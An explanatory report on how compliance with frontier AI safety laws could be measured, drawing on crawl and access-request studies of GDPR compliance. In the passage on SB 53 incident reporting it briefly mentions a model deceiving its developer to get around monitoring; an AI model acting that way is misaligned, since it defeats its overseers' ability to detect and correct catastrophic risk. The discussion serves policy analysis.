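# Measuring Compliance with AI Safety Laws: Methods from GDPR Research and Their Use on Frontier Developers

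## What it means to measure compliance, and the laws in question

Measuring compliance means finding out how far the organisations a law covers do what it requires. Regulators do this through inspections and audits. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups do it from outside, using whatever a company shows the public or must hand over on demand. A large body of this outside work concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. *SoK* (Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 270 computer-science papers on internet privacy laws, of which 87% dealt with the GDPR and 160 measured how organisations had put the rules into practice.

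Laws on the safety of the most capable AI models are much newer. The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. All three rely heavily on frontier developers, the companies that train these models, to assess their own products and report on them. Methods from privacy research may not carry over to these laws. Birrell and colleagues, considering only privacy laws, warn against applying results outside the culture, period and law they came from.

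### Documents, conduct and safety

Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In it, the developer promises to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it. Anyone can confirm that the document contains this promise. Whether staff ran the tests, and ran them on the version the company released, is a question about conduct, and the evidence is in the company's own records. Whether the released model would help someone make a weapon is a question about safety. Even honest tests can leave that question open, because they may miss an ability that a determined user later draws out.

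Measuring one of these does not measure the others. For example, the GDPR lets people ask a company for the data it holds on them, but the document the company sends in reply may not match its conduct. Birrell and colleagues report that work from 2022 found that the replies from many Android apps omitted types of data that researchers could see in the apps' network traffic. A study that only counted replies would have scored those apps as compliant.

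The gap between conduct and safety is wider in AI law because a developer may set its own standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for state legislators, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill prescribes no particular standard for what developers disclose. They must explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply in full by writing an undemanding framework and following it. Conversely, a company with a careful testing programme might break the law by publishing a report a week late, which would reveal little about its models.

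Some duties concern safety itself. Article 55 of the AI Act requires certain providers to mitigate systemic risks and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. To verify compliance with the cybersecurity duty, someone has to judge what level is adequate, which they cannot do by counting documents.

### The compliance rate and its denominator

The compliance rate is the share of organisations covered by a rule that comply with it. Those that comply are often easy to count, but the total number covered is often hard to determine.

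The same behavior can produce different compliance rates, depending on which companies a law covers. Suppose a law requires certain AI developers to publish a safety framework, and a researcher finds that 12 of 20 companies that train large models have published one. If the law covers all 20, the compliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. If it covers those 12 and only four of the others, the rate is 12 out of 16, or 75%. If it covers only those 12 because the other eight fall below its threshold, the rate is 100%.

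The numerator can change too. Suppose the law covers all eight silent companies but does not cover three of the twelve that published, which did so voluntarily. The rate is then 9 out of 17, or 53%. In general, with *c* companies known to be covered and compliant, and *s* silent companies of unknown status, the rate can be anywhere from *c*/(*c* + *s*) to 100%. A covered company that the researcher has never heard of reduces the lower bound further.

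Studies of cookie notices mostly avoid this problem because the GDPR applies to nearly any website that tracks visitors in the EU, so researchers can start from a ranking of popular sites. The problem is worst where each company decides for itself whether a law applies to it. Researchers studying New York City's rules for hiring software call the result "null compliance", meaning that when a document is missing, nobody outside the company can tell whether the company broke the law.

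### Potential violations, precision and recall

An outside study almost always finds only a potential violation, meaning a mismatch between the law and what a researcher or a program observed, on which no authority or court has ruled. The distinction between a potential violation and a legal one matters because much of the laws' wording needs interpretation. The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, and lawyers can disagree about how much detail is sufficient. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so an outsider might prove a statement false and still not know whether it broke the law.

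Programs that search for potential violations also make mistakes, and researchers describe those mistakes with two figures. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Recall is the share of real cases that the program flags. Take 1,000 websites, of which 200 break some rule. A program flags 150 sites, and 120 of those are real cases. Its precision is 120/150, or 80%, and its recall is 120/200, or 60%. A researcher who simply reported the flags would announce a violation rate of 15% when the true rate is 20%. If both figures are known, the correction is easy:

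real cases = flagged cases × precision ÷ recall = 150 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 200.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because someone can check a sample of the flagged sites by hand. Recall is harder, because someone has to search the 850 sites that the program passed for the remaining 80 cases, which are fewer than one in ten of those sites. If violations are rarer, a person has to read more sites to find any.

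Both figures also need a standard for what counts as correct, which is usually the researchers' own reading of the law. A precision of 80% then means that the researchers agree with four in five of the violations the program reports. A court might disagree with both the program and the researchers. There may also be only a dozen frontier developers, which is too few to estimate an error rate with any confidence, and one false accusation would distort the result.

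### The privacy rules behind the methods

Two EU laws govern the practices that privacy researchers have measured most. The ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get a visitor's consent before storing or reading information on their device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the visitor asked for. Under the GDPR, this consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The GDPR also gives people a right of access, which entitles them to a copy of their personal data and an explanation of how it is used, normally within one month.

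Even a rule as definite as that deadline has no single measured compliance rate. Birrell and colleagues collected estimates of the share of websites that miss it, which range from 24.4% to 46%. Compliance is hard to measure partly because companies start counting at different times, some at the first request and others only after the person has sent extra information. Some companies also replied that they had found no data, which a researcher may be unable to check.

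### The duties whose verification is at issue

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the EU market on or after that date, and older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the providers, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A recent amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems but did not change these dates.

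California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. An amending bill replaced nearly all of the text and moved the start date to 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026), which the official statute page confirms (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). As of early December 2026, the Act does not yet bind anyone. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

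The table below lists each duty and the public trace, if any, that it leaves. The EU entries follow the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which covers general-purpose models generally, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The California entries follow the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws.

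| Law | Duty | Who receives the result | Public trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Art. 53 | Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | AI Office and national authorities, on request | None |
| AI Act, Art. 53 | Information for companies that build the model into their own systems | Those companies | None required |
| AI Act, Art. 53 | Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Nobody named | None required |
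| AI Act, Art. 53 | Summary of the content used for training | The public | Yes |
| AI Act, Art. 55 | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Nobody named; the provider must document the tests | None required |
| AI Act, Art. 55 | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | Nobody named | None required, though outsiders can test a released model |
| AI Act, Art. 55 | Reports of serious incidents | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | None from the report itself |
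| AI Act, Art. 55 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Nobody named | None, unless a breach comes to light |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, which the developer must also follow | The public | Yes for the text, none for following it |
| SB 53 | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | The public | Yes |
| SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | None by company; anonymised annual report from 2027 |
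| SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| SB 53 | Whistleblower protection | Employees | Little; anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework and transparency reports | The public | Yes for the texts |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services | None by company; anonymised incident data in annual reports from 2028 |
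| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Disclosure statement identifying the developer and its main owners | The same office | Yes, a published list of those who filed |

Of the eight EU duties, only the training-content summary must be made public. Articles 53 and 55 apply confidentiality rules to whatever the authorities obtain. Some developers publish their evaluations at length anyway, but a missing evaluation report would not show a breach of Article 55. Signing the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that providers may rely on to demonstrate compliance, does not settle whether a provider complies either. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). Outsiders can see who signed, but whether the signatories follow the code is again a matter of conduct.

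California makes more information public, but its law allows gaps. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A transparency report is due when a company deploys a model, which AGORA's text of the act defines as making the model available to a third party. A model used only in-house therefore triggers no such report, and the summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from public-records requests.

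Earlier drafts would have required independent audits from 2030 and public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of both requirements among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The audits would have let someone other than the developer check its conduct directly.

Incident reports pose a different problem because a safe company and a secretive one would both file none. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A year without reports could also mean that nobody noticed an incident. The state's annual report will not name companies,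 so outsiders cannot match an incident they know about to a filing.

Whistleblower rules matter for measuring compliance because staff can see things that outsiders cannot. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A breach of this protection would probably become public only if someone sued.

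New York's RAISE Act copies much of the text of California's law but omits its whistleblower section. It is stricter in other respects. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### Who the laws cover

Both state laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they count it as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. EU law presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that computing power, 10^25 operations, though the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes this threshold as under review. Developers seldom publish how much computing power they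 used, and private companies need not publish their revenue. Because the state laws count training that has only begun, a company can fall under them before it has released anything.

In both states, every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so. A compliance rate for transparency reports could therefore mix companies that have a strong reason to comply and companies that have hardly any.

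Legislators recognized that it can be hard to tell who is covered. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027, aiming for ones that parties other than the developer can verify. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the systemic-risk condition or of learning that it will. The Commission may also designate a model that no provider has reported, and it must publish a current list of systemic-risk models.

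New York requires registration. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and a developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the Attorney General had announced a unit to enforce the law. The list of registered developers will be the closest either state has to a public denominator for compliance rates, but it will include only companies that filed. A developer that wrongly fails to file will be missing from the denominator, so any compliance rate calculated from the list may be too high.

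## Automated crawls of cookie notices

A crawl is an automated visit to many websites that records what each one shows and does. Crawls are well suited to checking compliance with the EU's consent rules because much of the evidence reaches the visitor's browser. Websites use a cookie notice, the pop-up or banner that appears on a first visit, to ask for permission to track people. They do much of their tracking with cookies, small pieces of data that they store in the browser and read back later. A program can therefore click "reject", record which cookies the site stores anyway, and compare what the notice offered with what the site did.

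Most earlier crawls either covered notices from a few suppliers, whose software has a known structure, or never clicked on anything. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) built a program that can handle almost any notice and ran it on about 97,000 websites.

### How the ETH Zurich crawl worked

To find sites that the GDPR covers, the researchers, at ETH Zurich, used Google's ranking of websites, which is based on browsing data from Chrome users who agree to share it. They took up to 10,000 of the most popular sites in each of 15 European countries, for a total of 97,090 websites. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that target people in the EU, so a site's popularity there is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that the law covers it. The program connected through German internet addresses so that sites would treat it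 as a European visitor. One desktop computer ran 30 browsers at once and processed 300 websites an hour. At that rate, the whole list would take about two weeks.

The program worked in eleven languages, which limited its coverage. The team dropped Greek after the translation software translated "Accept all cookies" as "Cookie policy". The program successfully crawled 85,443 sites.

Web pages do not label cookie notices in any standard way, so the crawler looked for elements on a public list that ad blockers use to hide cookie notices, and for elements that sit on top of the rest of the page, as pop-ups do. It kept an element only if the word "cookie" appeared in a sentence with a verb, which excluded footer links such as "cookie policy". On 500 sites that researchers checked by hand, it found 86.9% of the notices and had no false positives. An older method that relied on the ad-blocker list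 found 48.1%.

Next the program explored the notice by clicking. A click might open a further layer of settings, change a small setting such as a tick box, or make the notice vanish. When the notice vanished, the program wiped the browser's cookies, since they stored the visitor's choice and would keep the notice from reappearing. It then reloaded the page and repeated the clicks that led to the next unexplored button. It went no more than two layers deep and tried at most 50 elements at each point, because some notices list hundreds of advertising partners.

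The crawler used three classifiers, which are models that learn categories from labelled examples. The button classifier used each button's text to sort it as accept, reject, close, save, settings or other, with 95.1% accuracy. The crawler counted a button as a consent choice only if clicking it made the notice disappear.

The purpose classifier checked each sentence of the notice for mentions of purposes such as analytics or advertising. It was 97.6% accurate, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored 86%, because only 163 of the 1,171 training sentences mentioned such a purpose.

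The cookie classifier separated analytics and advertising cookies ("tracking cookies"), which need consent, from cookies that keep a site working. The researchers counted a site as tracking if it set at least two tracking cookies, because they wanted their estimate to err on the low side. Precision was 96.6% and recall 98.4% with a threshold of one cookie, 98.7% and 91.8% with two, and 99.3% and 79.0% with three.

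To see how each site responded to a user's choice, the crawler visited it up to five times. On separate visits, it accepted cookies, rejected them, closed the notice, saved the default settings, or left the notice alone. Each time, it then opened random pages of the site and scrolled to the bottom before recording the cookies, because Urban and colleagues had found that browsing beyond the front page raises the number of cookies by 36%.

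The researchers used a decision tree, a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions, to identify potential violations from these observations. If a site set tracking cookies and the crawler found no notice, the tree flagged a missing notice. If the notice had an accept button, the tree next checked for a reject button. If the notice had both, the tree checked for tracking cookies after the crawler had clicked "reject". The table shows the share of sites each check flagged and how each check performed on the 500 sites the researchers examined by hand.

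| Potential violation | Sites the check applied to | Share flagged | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking cookies but no notice | 64,828 with tracking cookies | 32.0% | 78.1% | 94.3% |
| Accept button but no reject button | 33,431 with an accept button | 56.7% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| Tracking after the visitor refuses | 16,231 with a reject button | 65.4% | 90.7% | 62.8% |
| Tracking before any choice | 48,843 with a notice | 73.4% | 91.2% | 86.5% |
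| Tracking after the visitor closes the notice | 4,974 with a close button | 77.5% | 94.7% | 58.1% |
| Tracking after the visitor saves the default settings | 12,951 with a save button | 69.0% | 91.1% | 66.1% |
| Tracking for a purpose the notice does not mention | 48,843 with a notice | 26.1% | 97.5% | 90.6% |

Of the 85,443 sites, 72.2% had at least one potential violation. Of the 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4% probably went on tracking visitors who had clicked it. Those 10,615 sites are 12.4% of all the sites crawled, but the program could not test whether most of the others respected refusals because it found no reject button on them.

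Some sites claim that they can track without consent because they have a "legitimate interest", another legal basis in the GDPR. Only 16.2% of the sites in question relied on this basis, and a taskforce of European data protection authorities has rejected its use for cookies.

### Correcting for the program's mistakes

Each classifier performs well alone, but the complete program caught only 49 of the 78 sites that ignored refusals in the hand-checked sample. To catch such a site, it has to find the notice, recognise the reject button and classify the cookies correctly, and an error at any step can make it miss the site.

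The same sample makes a correction possible. For missing reject buttons, precision was 91.5% and recall 65.2%. If the program flags 1,000 sites, about 915 of them are real cases, and those 915 are 65.2% of all the real cases there are:

1,000 × 0.915 ÷ 0.652 ≈ 1,403.

So 1,000 flagged sites correspond to about 1,400 real cases. This estimate is rough because recall was measured on 164 real cases, 107 of which were detected. With sampling error alone, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 73%, which puts the corrected count between about 1,260 and 1,580.

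A corrected count also needs a matching denominator. The program flagged 18,949 of the 33,431 notices with an accept button, and the correction raises that count to about 26,600. It would be a mistake to divide 26,600 by 33,431 and report 80%, because the researchers had restricted the check to notices where the program found an accept button, and about two-thirds of the missed cases were not among those notices. Without this restriction, recall would have been 88.2% and precision 85.6%.

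For other checks, the correction lowers the figure. When the program reported a missing notice, it was wrong more than a fifth of the time, mainly because it had overlooked the notice. Bouhoula and colleagues correct for these false alarms, which lowers their estimate from 32.0% to 25.0%. Adding the few missing notices that the program failed to report raises it to about 26.5%.

The researchers also warn that a court or authority could not impose a fine on the program's output without someone confirming it by hand.

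### Popular sites had better notices and worse conduct

Bouhoula and colleagues also crawled 20,000 lower-ranked sites to compare sites by popularity. Among the 1,000 most popular sites in each country, 24.4% of those that set tracking cookies had no notice, compared with 55.8% in the least popular group. Of the notices on the most popular sites, 54.6% lacked a reject button and 16.4% failed to mention a tracking purpose, compared with 63.8% and 35.0% in the least popular group.

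Popular sites did worse than less popular ones when the crawler refused consent. Among the most popular sites with a reject button, 70.1% set tracking cookies after the crawler clicked it, against 57.2% in the least popular group. Popular sites were also more likely to track visitors before they made any choice (75.7% against 68.2%). Researchers would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether popular sites comply more often, depending on whether they studied only the notices or only the response to refusals.

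The researchers describe the popular sites as keeping up "a façade of compliance", but they suspect a mixture of deceit and carelessness, which the crawl cannot distinguish. Tang, Bui and Shin (2025), in *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, attribute many ignored refusals to faulty installation. A site's developers have to mark each tracking script so that the consent software can block it, and load that software before any other script. If popular sites carry more trackers, their developers have more chances to make a mistake. These sites would also reach the two-cookie threshold more easily, which might explain part of the difference.

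### Why other crawls report different rates

Other crawls have produced rates from 5% to nearly 98%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers chose sites and what they counted.

*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) studied cookie notices that follow a standard from IAB Europe, an advertising trade body. Under it, the notice stores the visitor's choice as a short code listing the advertisers and purposes the visitor has agreed to, and advertisers on the page read the code. The researchers crawled 28,257 European sites, found 1,426 with such notices, and tested 560 of them extensively. They suspected at least one violation on 54% of the 560, most often pre-ticked options. But only 27 of the 560, or 5%, stored a code for full consent after the visitor had refused.

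Bouhoula and colleagues later tested refusals on 2,548 sites that used the same standard, and 81.9% of them set tracking cookies anyway. Both results could be correct, because a site that records a refusal accurately and then ignores it would pass Matte and colleagues' test but fail the later one. The sample had probably changed as well. Several suppliers seem to have dropped the standard after the Belgian authority questioned its legality, which may have left suppliers more willing to take risks.

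*Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues, 2022) found at least one potential violation on 94.7% of almost 30,000 websites. The researchers started from six million web domains and kept those that used one of three consent management platforms, companies whose software supplies cookie notices to many websites. These three publish a list of each site's cookies and their purposes, which the researchers compared with the cookies in the browser. The definition of a violation explains much of the 94.7%. The researchers looked for eight kinds of potential violation, including cookies missing from the list, which they found on 82.5% of sites, and cookies that lasted much longer than the list stated, which they found on 13.5%.

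Bouhoula and colleagues point out that most of these checks need details about individual cookies that privacy law does not require a site to publish. A site with a vaguer notice would therefore have made fewer statements that could be wrong. Both teams checked whether sites tracked users before they made any choice, and found similar rates of 69.7% and 73.4%. When the later team looked only at sites with the same three platforms as the earlier study, the rate was 66.0%, so those sites were somewhat more compliant than average.

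The same finding can be reported as two very different rates. Bollinger and colleagues report that 21.3% of sites set cookies after a refusal, while the later paper cites 66.4% from the same research. Both figures apparently count the same sites. The researchers could test refusals only on the roughly 9,600 sites that used Cookiebot, one of the three platforms, and 66.4% of those sites is close to 21.3% of the full sample.

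Tang and colleagues report the highest violation rates for cookie notices. Their program, ConsentChk, examined 1,793 popular English-language sites, again from selected platforms, through connections in eight regions. It found at least one violation on 96.18% of sites when connecting from the EU and on 97.72% when connecting from Michigan. A single cookie counted as a violation if it was missing from the site's list or remained in use after a refusal, whereas the ETH Zurich crawl required two tracking cookies.

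They also pooled ten rounds of crawling, which raises the rate even if no site changes. If a site sets an undeclared cookie on one visit in five, a single crawl has a 20% chance of detecting it, while ten crawls have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of detecting it at least once.

Michigan has no comparable consent law, so 97.72% cannot be a rate of law-breaking there. The researchers say that their "violations" may not breach any law. They mostly measured whether sites do what their own notices promise. Checking compliance with California's SB 53 calls for a similar comparison, since the law requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

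Two further studies examined the forms people fill in to open an account, subscribe to a newsletter or request a demonstration. *Breaking the Illusion* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read each site's privacy policy and work out when the site relies on consent. A web agent then searched for the matching form, and logical rules tested it for seven types of violation. The results section reports violations on 96.8% of 3,599 forms, but the abstract gives 94.1%, which fits better with the paper's statement that 5.9% complied fully.

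Whichever figure is right, it depends heavily on the rule that a form must explain how to withdraw consent. The program found no such information on 89.6% of forms. The paper's counts for five other types of violation add up to 1,230, so these can affect at most 34% of forms. Pre-ticked boxes, for example, appeared on 1.4%. If a regulator decided that a site may explain withdrawal in a linked privacy policy instead, the overall rate would fall sharply. The hand-checked sample also may not represent the full set. Of 150 randomly chosen forms, 99 (66%) lacked withdrawal information. The program agreed with the human checkers on nearly all of them, so its errors do not explain the difference from 89.6%.

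The other study, *Automating Website Registration for Studying GDPR Compliance* by Kubicek, Merane and colleagues, sent a crawler to 660,000 websites to sign up for accounts and newsletters under invented names, using a different email address for each site. Of the 33,899 sites that sent any email, 12,605 (37.2%) potentially broke the rules on consent to marketing, which is 1.9% of all the sites visited. Most of the 12,605 seem to have sent marketing without first checking that the address belonged to the person who had entered it.

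Errors by the program matter more in this study than in the others. For each of three kinds of violation in the forms, the researchers checked 40 flagged cases by hand and confirmed only 17, 12 and 12. The program had often mistaken a newsletter form for a registration form. Those three kinds make up a small part of the 37.2%, but the larger part is also affected by misclassification. In a sample of 100 sites, the program labelled 14 first emails as marketing when they were confirmations or requests to activate an account. The true rate is therefore probably lower than 37.2%.

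| Study | Sites or forms behind the rate | What counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matte and colleagues | 560 sites using one advertising standard | Faulty notices or stored consent | 54% |
| Bollinger and colleagues | Almost 30,000 sites using three platforms | Eight types, including errors in cookie lists | 94.7% |
| Kubicek and colleagues | 33,899 sites that sent email | Marketing email without proper consent | 37.2% |
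| Bouhoula and colleagues | 85,443 popular sites, any notice or none | Faulty notices, or at least two tracking cookies without consent | 72.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,793 sites using selected platforms | Any cookie that conflicts with the notice, over ten crawls | 96.18% (EU) |
| Li and colleagues | 3,599 web forms | Seven types, mostly missing withdrawal information | 94.1% or 96.8% |

Of these rates, which otherwise have a narrower scope, ETH Zurich's is the best estimate for popular European websites in general, because the study sampled sites regardless of who supplied their cookie notices.

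### When a regulator does the testing

Researchers usually publish only totals, partly to avoid accusing a site wrongly, but a regulator can contact each site and threaten it with a penalty. UK law on personal data is almost identical to the GDPR, and in January 2025 the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025), announced that it would bring the country's 1,000 most visited websites into compliance. It had already assessed the top 200 and raised concerns with 134 of them.

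The ICO tested whether a site stored advertising cookies before the visitor could choose, whether rejecting cookies was as easy as accepting them, and whether the site set advertising cookies without consent. By December, 979 of the 1,000 sites had passed their most recent test, but only 415 had done so without any intervention (ICO, 2025). The other 564 failed at first and then passed after the ICO contacted them. The ICO began with letters, opened investigations where those had no effect, and issued preliminary enforcement notices in 17 cases. By April 2026 the pass rate had reportedly reached 99% (Mondaq, *ICO Cookie Crackdown 2.0*).

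A change this large is good evidence that the pressure worked, though the letters may not have caused all of it. The ICO also approached the consent management platforms that serve nearly 80% of the top 500 sites, and the platforms changed their default settings, which can fix many sites at once. SCL's *ICO issues online tracking strategy update* reports that OneTrust and Usercentrics, for instance, produced UK templates that follow the regulator's guidance. Letters to individual sites also put more direct pressure on them than fines on other companies do. Researchers tried to measure the effect of such fines with a 31-country crawl from 2025 and a study of archived websites from 2018 to 2024.

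The 97.9% figure covers only three tests of advertising cookies, so it is not a compliance rate for UK cookie law as a whole. It also combines each site's latest result, so a site that passed and then went back to its old practices would still count as compliant until its next test. The ICO has said it will keep testing for this reason. Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* describes a scan of 200 sites that also counted analytics cookies. The scan found that 39% of the 1,731 cookies it identified were analytics or marketing trackers with no legitimate basis for running before consent. The two results may well be compatible, since they cover different cookies and the 97.9% is a share of sites rather than of cookies.

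Outsiders cannot settle the matter by repeating the ICO's tests. In April 2025, the ICO refused a freedom of information request to name the 1,000 websites and explain how it had chosen them (ICO, 2025). It argued that disclosure would harm its continuing work with the companies. It withheld the list again in March 2026 (ICO, *IC-479478-B9S0*, 2026). The public therefore cannot check the numerator or the denominator the ICO reported.

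In the EU, the European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, offers a website auditing tool (EDPB). Recent private testing suggests that audits would still find many problems. *Majority of European food and personal care brand websites send visitor data* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a survey by the agency Nixon of 200 well-known sites, 80% of which sent data to Google before the visitor had made a choice. This figure is not directly comparable with the 73.4% from ETH Zurich, because sending data is not the same as setting a tracking cookie.

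### What a crawl needs and what it cannot see

Crawls work for cookie notices because thousands of organisations publish them, the notices offer roughly the same few choices, and the cookies have a common format. Researchers can therefore collect enough labelled examples to train a classifier and test it on enough sites to measure its errors. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, and their safety frameworks have no common format. A program could usefully record when a developer changes or removes its framework, but there are few enough frameworks for one person to read them all.

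The rule must also reduce to questions that a program can answer, and stay the same long enough for the results to be useful. The EU is now revising its cookie rules. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed a proposal on signals that would carry a visitor's choice to websites. If such signals replaced notices, crawlers would have to test whether sites obey them, and much of the software for finding and clicking buttons would be obsolete.

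Crawlers can have trouble accessing even public websites. Kubicek and colleagues loaded 90.6% of sites when they disguised their crawler as an ordinary visitor, and 70% when they did not. About a third of the sites also used puzzles to block programs, and the team paid a service whose workers solved them. A company that can recognise the crawler could show it a more compliant site than the one real visitors see. A company could also design notices to fool the researchers' classifiers. Bouhoula and colleagues thought their results were safe from this because they had not yet released their software, but a regulator that tests the same sites repeatedly could not rely on that for long.

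The largest gap is what happens on a company's own servers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a company honours a person's choice once it has the data, passes the data to others, or has a working withdrawal process. Cookie crawls have the same limit, so a site that passes every test may still be misusing the data it collects. Crawls can also miss tracking that does not use cookies, such as recognising a device from its settings.

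Researchers can sometimes detect that a company has shared personal data by giving it something traceable. Kubicek and colleagues used a separate email address for each website, so they could tell which site had passed an address on. For 1.6% of the sites that sent email, messages also came from senders the site had not declared, and the address given to one site reached 56 undeclared domains. But the method detects a transfer only if the recipient writes to the address, so it would miss the sale of a list to a buyer who used it only to build profiles.

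## Experiments with subject access requests

Web crawlers cannot reach the data a company keeps on its own servers, so researchers have used subject access requests to find out what it holds. These are demands for personal data under a right of access such as the GDPR's. Researchers send much the same request to a set of organisations, then score whether each one answers, how quickly and completely it does so, and how carefully it checks the requester's identity.

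The person making the request can be real or invented. *Lessons in VCR Repair* (Samarin, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) used invented names and addresses to study Android apps, so any data a company returned must have come from the test. This would not work well for data brokers, which sell information about people they have no dealings with. They are unlikely to hold anything on an invented person. For the largest study of brokers, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), a team member therefore sent 454 requests under their own name. For *Let My Data Go* (2026), researchers used invented identities to ask brokers to delete data or stop selling it. They could contact only 322 brokers about deletion and 358 about sales, partly because they could not or would not make up details such as Social Security numbers.

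### Requests to 326 organisations

Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues (2020), in *GDPR*, started from the 50 most popular websites in each category of a 2019 traffic ranking. They kept sites that let people register and offered a language spoken in the EU, then added a few banks, transport companies, mobile operators and advertising trackers. They opened an account on each website and used it, playing videos and saving favourites, so that the company would have personal data to hand over. Of the resulting 341 organisations, nine offered no way to make a request and six accepted requests only by post or by a phone call outside Europe. The team sent requests to the other 326.

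Of the 326 organisations, 212 (65%) supplied the data, 92 did not handle the request within the legal time, and 13 refused. The remaining nine could not be reached, for instance because a form was broken or a mailbox was full. Those that supplied data took 16.4 days on average, but 23 of them missed the legal deadline, so only 189 organisations (58% of the 326) supplied data on time.

All 13 websites that refused had privacy policies that did not mention the right of access, and all 13 argued that the GDPR did not apply to them. If they were right, they should be excluded from the denominator, which raises the share of websites that supplied data to 68%. However, they had let Europeans register, which is some evidence that the law covered them.

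Of the 264 organisations whose policies mentioned the right of access, 195 (74%) supplied data, compared with 17 of the 53 (32%) whose policies did not mention it. A study that contacts only companies with a published procedure will therefore probably overestimate compliance.

### What counts as an answer

For *The Unwanted Sharing Economy* (2018), Urban, Tatang and colleagues sent access requests to 36 online advertising companies in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, and again in September. These companies often know people only by an identifier stored in a cookie, so the researchers let an automated browser visit websites for about 72 hours, copied the identifiers from its cookies, and quoted them in the requests. They also asked where the data came from, whether the company used it for profiling, and who else received it. The table shows how many companies had reached each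 outcome after 30 days.

| Outcome | June | September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplied data | 13 | 8 |
| Replied that it held no data | 7 | 13 |
| Refused because it could not confirm the person's identity | 1 | 1 |
| Had not finished | 11 | 9 |
| Never replied | 4 | 5 |

Five fewer companies supplied data in September than in June, although the number that answered rose from 20 to 21 if replies of "no data" count as answers. Some of the "no data" replies may have been true, since a company might record only events that the automated browser never triggered, such as clicks on advertisements. The researchers were sceptical of others, because it is hard to see why a company would put a personal identifier in a cookie and store nothing under it. In June, two companies demanded a signed affidavit and a copy of an identity document before replying that they held no data.

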